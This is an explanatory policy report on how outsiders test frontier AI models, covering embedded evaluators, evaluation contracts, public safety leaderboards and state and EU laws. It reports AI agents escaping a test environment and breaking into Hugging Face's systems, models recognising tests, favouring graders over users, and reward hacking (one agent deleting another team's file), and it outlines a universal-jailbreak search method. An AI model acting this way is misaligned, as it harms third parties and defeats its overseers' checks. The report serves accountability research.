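A company could truthfully say after any of these exercises that outsiders had been involved in its testing, but only some of the exercises could produce results that contradict the company's conclusions. The Forum even allows internal staff to do open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. It also lets the developer decide when outside work happens and how deep it goes, and it presents its report as a description of current practice because no agreed standards exist.

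### The government institutes, METR and Apollo Research

Government institutes are the natural choice for testing on classified subjects, where the Forum accepts that developers may lack the data or expertise. Neither the British nor the American institute can force a company to hand over a model, so both depend on the access each company agrees to give. The American institute, CAISI, has five agreements with developers. NIST announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

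METR has tested models with developers' help since GPT-4 and the first Claude in March 2023. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, published by METR, includes a dated list of its work. The list marks most assessments as partnerships, including those of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but marks others, of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, as having no company involvement. METR takes no payment for these assessments, though companies supply access and free use of their models. It also reviews developers' own risk reports, and the Forum would class these reviews as confirmation. In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

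Apollo Research's work with OpenAI has been closer to joint research. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier projects in which the two organisations stress-tested OpenAI's anti-scheming training and studied how models behave when they recognise that they are being tested. They also found that models increasingly favoured their graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continued. Apollo therefore knows OpenAI's methods better than a newcomer would, but it now has to judge a company that has long been its partner.

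### How outsiders tested OpenAI's o3

Outsiders examined OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025 and later across its training, so their findings show what different kinds of access can reveal.

In a survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). Evaluators received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch. Early access helps when final versions arrive late, because evaluators can develop their tests on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important ones on a later one. METR dates its assessment 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3. OpenAI said it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so the company decides what appears there.

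Research published in 2026 examined how o3 changed during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a study by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. During one stage of reinforcement learning, the rate at which o3 voiced this recognition rose from 2% to over 20%. A separate study by Højmark and colleagues found that o3 also became more inclined to pursue whatever earned a reward. These findings are also relevant to the pre-release results, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

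OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. The tests covered long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, attempts to escape oversight, planning laboratory work, and offensive hacking. OpenAI says these tests supplement those it runs under its own safety framework.

### Embedded evaluators

In the testing described so far, the developer shares parts of its work with an outside evaluator. An embedded evaluator instead works inside the company, usually in its offices, with access close to that of an employee. The first trial of this arrangement was METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. The second followed an accident that summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

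METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the behaviour of those agents. OpenAI first allowed two days on site and later agreed to two more visits, for six days in all. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access data from the infrastructure. They also had far more material than they could read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

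In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessors. Amodei argued that embedded evaluators were key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by promising evaluators employee-like access. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles, including one that gives the company time to fix problems before publication, for outside assessors (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

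Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic is creating lower levels of access for other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the narrowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

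OpenAI announced its own pilots on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Apollo's project, the most clearly defined, will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that no model attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitoring could detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

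| Evaluator and developer | People and time | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Small pilot |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Three people, six days | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | Could not query the model involved |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, with ongoing access promised | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
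| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly resist control | Staff approved by OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Not announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six weeks | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models and approved staff |
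| Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Not announced | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called OpenAI's pilots much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

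In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That gap is probably more serious than the short timetables. Apollo may be able to answer its four questions without reading Slack, because they concern the behaviour of models. But an evaluator checking whether staff obey safety rules under pressure needs to see how they normally talk to one another.

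Staff may also be wary of talking. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. He asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

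### Contract terms

Evaluators could avoid some of these negotiations if they and the developer agreed on detailed terms before work began. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes what the contract should contain.

Evaluators would get the same access as the developer's senior staff who do similar work, such as risk assessors or alignment researchers. If they found something unexpected, they could request more access through a set procedure, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for any refusal. Under the Frontier Model Forum's rule, by contrast, assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, so evaluators have to justify each request. OpenAI's pilots are closer to the Forum's rule because each begins with an agreed scope and the access needed for it.

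**Security duties.** In return, evaluators would accept background checks and use developer-managed laptops. Besides the usual logs and time limits, the developer could escort evaluators in sensitive areas and quickly cut off access if something went wrong. These controls take time, and strict ones could stop an evaluator from following an unexpected lead. They may still widen access overall, since a developer that can watch how an evaluator uses its data has less reason to withhold it.

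**Notes and records.** The contract would say who keeps the evaluator's notes, for how long, and whether copies may leave the building. A ban on taking copies away could make a developer more willing to show sensitive material on site. But if the developer can read or delete the notes, it can see which questions the evaluator is pursuing and may later control the only evidence for a finding. A neutral party could hold the notes in escrow instead. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what an employee has told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

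An evaluator who hopes for a job or another contract with the company has a reason to soften the findings. The proposed remedies, borrowed from banking, auditing and nuclear power, are a waiting period before an evaluator may join a developer, rotation of staff between reviews, and disclosure of financial and personal ties. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. Rotation is difficult in AI because few people can do the work, and each newcomer has to learn the company's systems. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, wants evaluators to keep editorial control, avoid significant commercial ties and refuse any payment that depends on the result.

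Anthropic similarly says in its published criteria that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is harder to reconcile with such rules. Its researchers will use Goodfire's platform to help OpenAI improve its models, which thezvi likens to contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, the project looks more like supplementation than a check on OpenAI's claims.

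The developer would promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith testing within the agreed scope. The contract would also preserve the evaluators' right to act as whistleblowers and say what happens if a court demands their records. Companies have some reason to worry about such demands, since a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report after a data breach.

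### Who chooses the evaluator

Even with a good contract, the developer chooses who evaluates its models. Experts have questioned the independence of embedded evaluators for this reason, according to NDTV. A company can pick organisations whose methods suit it, invite them when it expects a good result, and decline to invite them again. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says one-off reviews are especially open to this kind of selection. It also discusses exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the findings were published. These might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but the public would then hear mainly about the reviews that went well.

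METR's history with Anthropic is some evidence against the worry that developers will drop evaluators who publish critical findings. METR publicly reported several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, and by October Anthropic had given it more access. But this is a single case, and Anthropic was promoting embedded evaluation to the rest of the industry at the time, so it had more to lose than most companies by dropping METR.

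Supporters of private agreements reply that the developer and evaluator can set access rights beforehand, so that the developer cannot restrict a review after it produces unwelcome findings. The two can also agree on events that would trigger a new review, such as a serious incident, a large jump in capability or the failure of a safety control. An evaluator with a continuous presence would not need a new invitation for each review.

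These measures would protect a review already under way, but they would not require a developer to sign another contract when the first one ended. The developer might also be the only one to know that a triggering event had occurred. Enforcement is another problem, because an evaluator that lost access would have to take legal action against a company whose cooperation it needs for its next project.

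OpenAI has a preliminary agreement with METR for a second project, on monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope. Transluce and OpenAI describe their plan for a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access, only as a shared intention. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right does not give Apollo more access, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to hide a refusal to grant it.

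### What published safety frameworks promise

A developer could limit its freedom to withdraw by promising outside tests in its safety framework, which is its policy for managing catastrophic risks. The leading frameworks make only conditional promises. Anthropic's policy provides for evaluations by its own staff and by external parties "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind's includes external evaluations on the same condition. OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". In practice the developer decides what is appropriate or feasible, so any of these companies could release a model without outside testing and not clearly break its word.

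In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found similar wording across the industry. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" even for major steps like pausing development. The researchers scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, so many developers had not promised a strong internal check either.

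Low scores may partly reflect how new the field is, but a company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would score 54%. Developers could therefore commit to much more by copying what their rivals have already promised.

The scores measure what companies promise, and a company may do more in practice. Anthropic gave METR six desks and a set of company laptops, for example, which its policy did not require. But a developer can withdraw access it never promised without breaking a commitment. Companies may also have a legal reason to use loose wording such as "as appropriate", which makes a promise hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million under a Californian law for violating its own framework.

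## Testing released models without the developer's cooperation

An evaluator that buys access like any other customer doesn't depend on a developer's promises. It chooses which models to test, how to test them and when to publish. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that when developers grant private access, "you have to stay on their good side". He blamed this dependence for short testing windows and limited access.

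### The case for keeping a distance

Being free to choose which models to test matters most when a company would rather not be tested. AILuminate has no grade for xAI's Grok 3 Preview or for one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models because MLCommons lets providers opt out. In 2026, a later Grok model came last in a public test by FAR.AI, and a later Nemotron model came last in one by Gray Swan. The omitted models might have done better, but a buyer who relied on AILuminate had no way to find out.

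An outsider can also give every company the same test. Developers have usually described their safeguards in their own terms and compared each model with its predecessor, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Such a comparison can show that a model has improved, but not whether it is safer than a rival. Someone who is refused by one model can try another, so the public's safety depends heavily on the weakest of the leading models. Even a thorough study of one cooperative company would not show which model that is.

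Finally, a customer tests the product that attackers can actually use, with whatever filters and monitoring the company has added.

### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, launched its leaderboard on 29 July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ranked one current model from each of four companies and also tested three earlier models. They wanted to know how easily an attacker could find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a given subject.

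The team wrote 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Outside specialists reviewed the more technical half. The team then prepared 1,500 jailbreaks by combining 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer composed the other 500. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain (75%).

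Testing every jailbreak on every request against four models would have taken 2.16 million prompts, which the team could not afford. It therefore tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least four. It tested these on 24 new requests, again keeping those that worked on at least half, and then on the full 72. The first stage needed only 240,000 prompts and probably lost few good attacks. If each request is an independent trial, a jailbreak that works 75% of the time has about a 3% chance of failing on five or more of the first eight.

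| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The gap is too large to be due to sampling chance. More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5, and none were against the top two models. Such attacks on the top two may still exist, because finding none in 1,000 random attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so several hundred thousand could work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which tend to be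 more effective against well-defended models.

The grader was GPT-5.4-mini, made by one of the ranked companies. FAR.AI staff checked it against their own judgement of 600 answers from models by all four companies. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not real jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. If it missed the same share of every attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score about 76%, just above the 75% threshold. In biology, where it missed 33%, such an attack would score 67% and fail. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since the team found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the true totals are probably higher than the published ones, especially in biology.

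The test also did not establish whether the harmful answers were accurate, so it measures how often safeguards fail and not how much an attacker would gain.

FAR.AI accessed all the models through their companies' interfaces. Timm and colleagues acknowledge outside help only from the two firms whose specialists reviewed the requests. Before publication, FAR.AI sent developers an unredacted report so that they could correct factual errors and improve their defences. This gives companies time to fix weaknesses before the public hears of them, but not to prepare for the test. MLCommons, by contrast, warns developers before it tests their models.

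### Scale's DualChem

Scale AI, a company that builds tests for businesses and governments, released DualChem in October 2026. It developed the benchmark with the American government centre CAISI, which had recently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the two worked under a joint research agreement announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the benchmark's subject.

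DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are realistic and their answers could be used for good or harm, whereas FAR.AI's requests were meant to be clearly harmful. A model that refused every DualChem question would be useless to honest chemists.

Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. A high score does not mean a model is safe, since a model that knows more chemistry could also give more help to someone making a weapon. Accuracy also doesn't directly measure "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what a person already knows. Measuring that would require comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

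More worryingly, the models' ratings of how dangerous a question was differed significantly from the experts', and when the models did recognise a question as dual-use, they usually answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but she found no such relationship.

FedScoop does not report how the models ranked, and it does not mention whether their developers helped with the testing or were warned about it. Scale did not publish the questions because it wanted to avoid contamination, but the companies whose services received the questions could have logged them.

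### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. Two days later, it had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, although few models had results for every benchmark. It covered 54 models on safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, but only 20 on reward hacking, in which an AI agent satisfies a scoring system without properly doing the task.

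*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a reward-hacking test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

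With 25 scenarios, always cheating in one of them adds four percentage points to a model's average. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models is smaller than that, so it could come from a single scenario. The difference between any of these three and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large to come from a single scenario.

The ranking of models changes with the hazard. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Results also vary between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of reward-hacking runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. For a buyer, a company's general reputation is therefore a poor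 substitute for results on the particular model and hazard.

The tracker's chemical and biological scores give the chance of a failure in one attempt, while its prompt injection scores allow 15 attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical score of 1.4% therefore can't be compared directly with Gemini 4 Argon's prompt injection score of 2.3%. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance per attempt would become about 19% over 15 attempts and 51% over 50. Real attempts are not independent, but Gray Swan found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

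Gray Swan also collects attacks through public competitions and has paid more than $1 million in prizes. Between 16 and 27 November 2026, 4,508 people, more than most evaluators could hire, made 5.7 million attempts to break anonymised models. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and about a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once.

Gray Swan (2026) says it worked with NVIDIA, one of the developers it ranked, to build 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, on subjects such as data protection and bias. The tracker's list of changes also mentions a "Meta credit" on the reward-hacking test, which suggests that Meta contributed to it in some way. NVIDIA came last in prompt injection, but that test was not one of the 12, so the result does not show that NVIDIA's involvement did no harm. Gray Swan's announcement mentions no advance warning to the developers it ranked.

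### What outsiders cannot see

A customer can test a model only after its release, so none of the three public benchmarks could have caught the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal testing.

Customers also see only the combined effect of a model and its safeguards. When Claude Fable 5 refuses a request about explosives, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a separate filter, and an outsider can't switch off either to find out. A wrong answer in DualChem is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the chemistry knowledge or may be withholding it. Brundage and colleagues therefore regard tests of public products as valuable but insufficient.

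The products can change during a test. FAR.AI tested the latest models from four companies in the week of 29 June, then had to test newer ones from three of those companies two weeks later. The newer models had new names, but a company may add a filter or standing instruction without announcing it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions end. An outside evaluator often won't know when they end, but it can rerun a small, fixed sample at intervals. A sudden jump in the score would suggest that something had changed.

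Faults in the service can distort scores in either direction. An error message or a cut-off answer contains no harmful instructions, so it can make a model look safer than it is. If an overloaded provider substitutes a weaker model, that model may have poorer defences and make the product look less safe. An evaluator working with the developer can ask its engineers what went wrong, but one testing as a customer usually has to infer it from the answers.

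Test settings can cause smaller distortions. Timm and colleagues let Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol write up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer and Grok 4.5 up to 30,000, but limited Gemini 3.1 Pro to 8,192. A short limit could cut off the harmful part of a long answer. They found possible cut-offs in fewer than 0.1% of cases, so the lower limit probably made little difference.

Request limits can also force an evaluator to use a smaller sample or spread a test over several weeks, which makes the model more likely to change before the test ends. Private access does not always remove these limits. Axios reports that evaluators testing unreleased models often share one interface with a usage cap.

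### Restrictive terms and suspended accounts

A safety test can look exactly like an attack, because the evaluator sends thousands of requests for dangerous information and keeps trying to get around refusals. A responsible company should try to stop such behaviour, but being able to close an evaluator's account also gives it some power over who may criticise its product.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies and enforcement practices of seven major developers. Leading companies' terms prohibited outside safety research, so researchers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. The terms barred them from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to study threats to national security. Companies had also suspended researchers who reported flaws.

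These rules have not prevented all such work. FAR.AI and Gray Swan both published jailbreak results in 2026. The rules may deter a university student more than an established organisation, which can afford lawyers and often knows people at the companies. If so, the public would hear mostly from a small group of evaluators with good industry connections.

Suspending accounts can also distort the results. If a company blocks an evaluator halfway through testing, the models of more tolerant companies will have faced more attacks and may look worse for that reason. Yet account bans are a defence, because a criminal who sends thousands of dangerous requests might be caught before finding one that works, and a price such as $58 does not account for that risk.

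### The proposal for a safe harbour

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour that would protect people from punishment for testing AI systems in good faith. Stanford HAI supports the idea and calls it a priority for policymakers. To remove the present risks, a safe harbour would have to cover both lawsuits and account suspensions, because a researcher whose account is suspended can't log in to test the system even if the company has promised not to sue.

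Computer security is the precedent for protecting this kind of research. Many software companies promise not to pursue researchers who look for flaws responsibly, there are accepted ways to report flaws, and the US Department of Justice provides legal safeguards. AI safety research often involves the same kind of work but has no comparable protection.

It is hard to tell who is acting in good faith. Someone trying to build a weapon could claim to be a researcher, and even an honest tester might publish a method that others could misuse. Brundage and colleagues propose "targeted" safe harbours that protect only people who follow established good practice and that keep everyone liable for real damage. Strict conditions would exclude more impostors, but they could also exclude independent researchers who lack the staff or credentials to meet them. Stanford HAI wants a safe harbour partly to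 increase the number and variety of people doing this work. If each developer decided who qualified, it would regain much of the control that outside testing is meant to avoid.

A workable rule might be based on testers' conduct instead of their credentials. It could require them to avoid other customers' data, report serious flaws privately and withhold dangerous details. FAR.AI withheld such details when it published a redacted report and offered the full one to governments, developers and established security researchers. A company could still ban an account that broke these conditions, but would have to give a reason.

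Companies had adopted little of this by February 2025. In 2023 many had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, and some paid researchers who found security flaws. But none of the seven developers in Stanford HAI's review offered comprehensive protection for safety research. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbours among the steps for governments and developers to take. The contracts proposed for embedded evaluators include a promise not to sue, but it would protect only people the developer had invited.

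### Degrees of distance

The organisations behind these public tests also work with the industry. FAR.AI has helped several developers improve their safeguards by testing models before and after release, according to its *AI Security & Red-Teaming*. It also leads a group building tests for the European Union's AI Office. Scale builds evaluation tools for private customers and governments, and its partner CAISSI has agreements to test developers' unreleased models. Gray Swan conducts private evaluations for AI companies and sells protection against the kinds of attack it measures. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself, controls the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest.

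These ties have some benefits. People who have worked inside a company know where its defences tend to fail, and a developer is more likely to act on a warning from someone it trusts. But an evaluator still has an incentive to soften its findings to protect future work, even when it tests through an ordinary customer account. Earlier work for a company can also affect its ranking even if the evaluator is unbiased. A company that had hired FAR.AI could already have fixed the weaknesses that FAR.AI's tools are good at finding. Its users would be safer, but its lead over a company that had never hired FAR.AI would partly reflect practice against the same evaluator.

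## Requiring outside evaluation by law

Outsiders can examine unreleased models only as long as the developer consents, unless a law requires the developer to give them access. California, Illinois, New York and the European Union have all adopted measures on outside evaluation since 2025, but most of these require companies to report on outside testing or regulate the people who do it, and few require companies to undergo it.

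### The case for a legal duty

As long as outside evaluation is voluntary, the companies most likely to do badly can opt out. Developers have kept some models out of AILuminate's published grades, and in the leading safety frameworks they promise external tests only under certain conditions. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few companies. The company sets the terms of an evaluation whether it only agrees to it or also pays for it.

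Cooperating voluntarily can also hurt a developer commercially. A developer that gives evaluators a month before a launch may lose ground to a rival that gives them a day, and a critical report hurts only the company that allowed it. If every large developer had to accept the same scrutiny, inviting it would no longer put a cautious company at a disadvantage.

Kalkar and colleagues also argue, from the economics of safety regulation, that people who carry on a risky activity usually know the most about its dangers but may spend too little on studying or reducing them. AI developers fit this description well, since they hold the training records, the internal test results and the models.

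Polls show public support for the idea. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if this slowed development. They also cite a survey by the organisation Fathom, in which 67% had a positive impression of independent verification organisations. Fathom has an interest in the result, because the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists it as the source of California's bill to create such organisations.

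### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a licensed body of experts that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and risk. Several states had passed laws on IVOs by the time Kalkar and colleagues published their paper in November 2026. They support the idea but think lawmakers are legislating faster than anyone is designing the institutions around it. Some of the group work for evaluation organisations, which would gain business from such a system.

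Under one proposal, lawmakers decide which uses of AI need independent verification, based on how severe and how reversible the harm could be. They might require it when an employer uses a model to screen job applicants but not when someone uses it to draft emails. A designation body licenses each independent verification organisation (IVO) for particular kinds of work, so an IVO qualified to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically assess a system's hacking abilities. A separately governed fund then assigns an IVO to each job. The company can object to a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it cannot choose the IVO.

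Before testing a system, the IVO writes a plan that states its question, the exact version it will test, its methods and the evidence it needs. A company that objects to a request for evidence must suggest an alternative, and if the two sides can't agree, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar procedure for researchers who want data from large online platforms.

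An IVO that still lacks evidence could report that it was unable to reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues want this to count as a valid result, because otherwise a company could avoid a bad finding by holding back data. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide what to do about each report. A report would apply only to the version and use that the IVO had tested. That limit is sensible, but it would create a lot of work. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, so checking every release would take about six assessments a year for each company, not counting the products that other firms build on those models.

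The paper also criticises current bills for focusing narrowly on catastrophes. A draft that Anthropic offered to Congress, for example, would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of an event that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Most of the harms that AILuminate tests for, such as defamation or encouragement of self-harm, would rarely come near that threshold but are much more common.

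### The older institutions behind the proposal

Kalkar and colleagues borrow parts of their design from other industries:

- **Company audits.** The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies. Federal law compels the listed companies to fund it.
- **Financial supervision.** Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a bank or other regulated firm by an independent "skilled person", at the firm's expense.
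- **Medicines.** Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their clinical trials. The Food and Drug Administration still decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell.
- **Social media.** Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about deleted posts and similar decisions, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million. The trust protects money already paid in, but the board depends on Meta to keep adding to it.

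These precedents support some parts of the proposal better than others. American listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors, and the compulsory fee funds the PCAOB, which supervises those auditors. The PCAOB is a good model for rechecking finished audits, but a poor one for taking the choice of auditor away from the company. Drug regulation separates payment from control more fully, but the Food and Drug Administration is a government agency with established methods for judging trials, and it can keep a product off the market, which IVOs could not do. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies their system needs do not yet exist.

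### Duties to disclose outside testing

A company with a duty to disclose must tell the public what outside testing took place, but it can comply by reporting that there was none.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including its approach to using outside assessors. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, though the law sets no minimum level of involvement.

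New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state requires independent audits of developers' compliance, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

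*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. However, the law firm Akerman noted in 2026 that neither California nor New York had a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework.

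Disclosure still puts some pressure on developers. Buyers can see which developers report no outside testing, and in California a developer that breaks its published framework risks a fine.

### Duties to undergo it

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring outside testing of models. Under its safety chapter, developers must bring in independent evaluators and give them adequate access, but the chapter covers only the most capable models, those that the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk.

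Few evaluators are available, so the exemption for developers that search for a qualified one and find none could matter a lot. Signing the code is also voluntary, although the AI Act's own duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

Illinois has the only American law that requires outside scrutiny of developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit requirement on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The thresholds for large developers are the same as in California. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million.

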